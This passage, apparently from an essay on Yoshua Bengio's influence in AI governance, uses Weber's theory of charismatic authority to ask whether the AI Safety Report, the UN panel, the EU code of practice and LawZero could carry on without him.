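All these bodies also drew on a field that other people had built. AI Impacts began asking researchers about the consequences of advanced AI in 2016, when Bengio was still focused mainly on making the technology work. Stuart Russell had been writing about controlling AI for years before he and Bengio testified together. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety wrote the two texts that Bengio signed in 2023. Bengio's contribution was to bring their arguments to people who had not listened before.

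His many appointments are also weaker evidence of his influence than they seem. Kahl notes that when Britain made Bengio chair of the Report, it cited his seat on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of accumulation the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that says those who have will be given more. Several organisations may have independently judged Bengio the best candidate, or they may have relied on one another's choices, and an outsider can't tell which from his list of titles.

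### Personal authority and the office

In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, described three kinds of authority that people accept as legitimate. Traditional authority rests on long custom. Legal authority rests on rules and belongs to an office, so people obey a tax inspector whoever she is. Charismatic authority rests on the belief that a particular person, such as a prophet or a great military leader, has extraordinary qualities.

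Charisma is unstable because it belongs to the person and may disappear when the person dies, leaves or fails. If followers want the movement to last, they have to turn the charisma into something more ordinary, a process Weber called routinisation. They need a way to choose successors, and the staff need salaries and settled duties. The leader or the inner circle may choose an heir. People may also come to believe that the special quality belongs to the office. In the Catholic Church, for instance, a priest's power to give the sacraments comes from his ordination, not his character.

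Much of Bengio's authority comes from expertise that other scientists can examine, but part of it is personal in Weber's sense. Governments could not find another Turing Award winner who had helped create the technology, changed his mind about it and become the most cited scientist alive. An organisation that depends on his biography will have trouble replacing him, however good its statutes are.

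The British contract with Mila shows how hard it can be to separate Bengio from the office of chair. When the government skipped a competition for the contract, the first reason it gave was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of ...". This made practical sense, since the writers had to answer to the chair and Mila could employ them. But a new chair from Oxford or Singapore might reasonably want a team closer to home, and half the Report's staff structure would then be far from the chair.

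The Report's rules give the Chair the final word, so a successor would inherit all of Bengio's formal power over the text. Britain may already need to decide who should be Chair, because Kahl found that Bengio's last documented term ended on 31 March 2026 and identified no renewal. He may have continued under an unpublished arrangement. Still, a project meant to outlast its first Chair would benefit if governments could easily learn who held the post and until when.

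The UN panel has done the most to separate the role of co-chair from the person holding it. The General Assembly decided how the panel would choose its co-chairs before anyone knew who they would be. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and agreed on recusals where necessary. If Bengio left, the members would presumably elect somebody else under the same rules, and Ressa could keep the work going in the meantime. Both original co-chairs are still in place, so the panel has not yet had to replace one.

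Bengio and the other experts who wrote the code of practice handed over the text in July 2025. Their appointments have ended, and the AI Office has used the code since then without needing their approval. In Weber's terms, this is the most complete transfer of authority in Bengio's record, and it involved the work over which he had the least personal control. When the code becomes outdated, he can only ask the Commission to improve it.

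LawZero has done the least to separate itself from Bengio, which is natural for a laboratory less than two years old. Ramadori could continue to run its operations, and the board could appoint a new scientific director. But Bengio is the only board member with the training to assess the research programme, so the other directors would struggle to judge candidates to lead it. They would also have to persuade Canada and Germany that LawZero was still the laboratory those governments had promised to fund. Mila offers some hope, because its search committee found a successor in about six months. But Larochelle took over an institute with well over a hundred professors and many lines of research, while LawZero is built around one big idea that a new director would need the freedom to reject.
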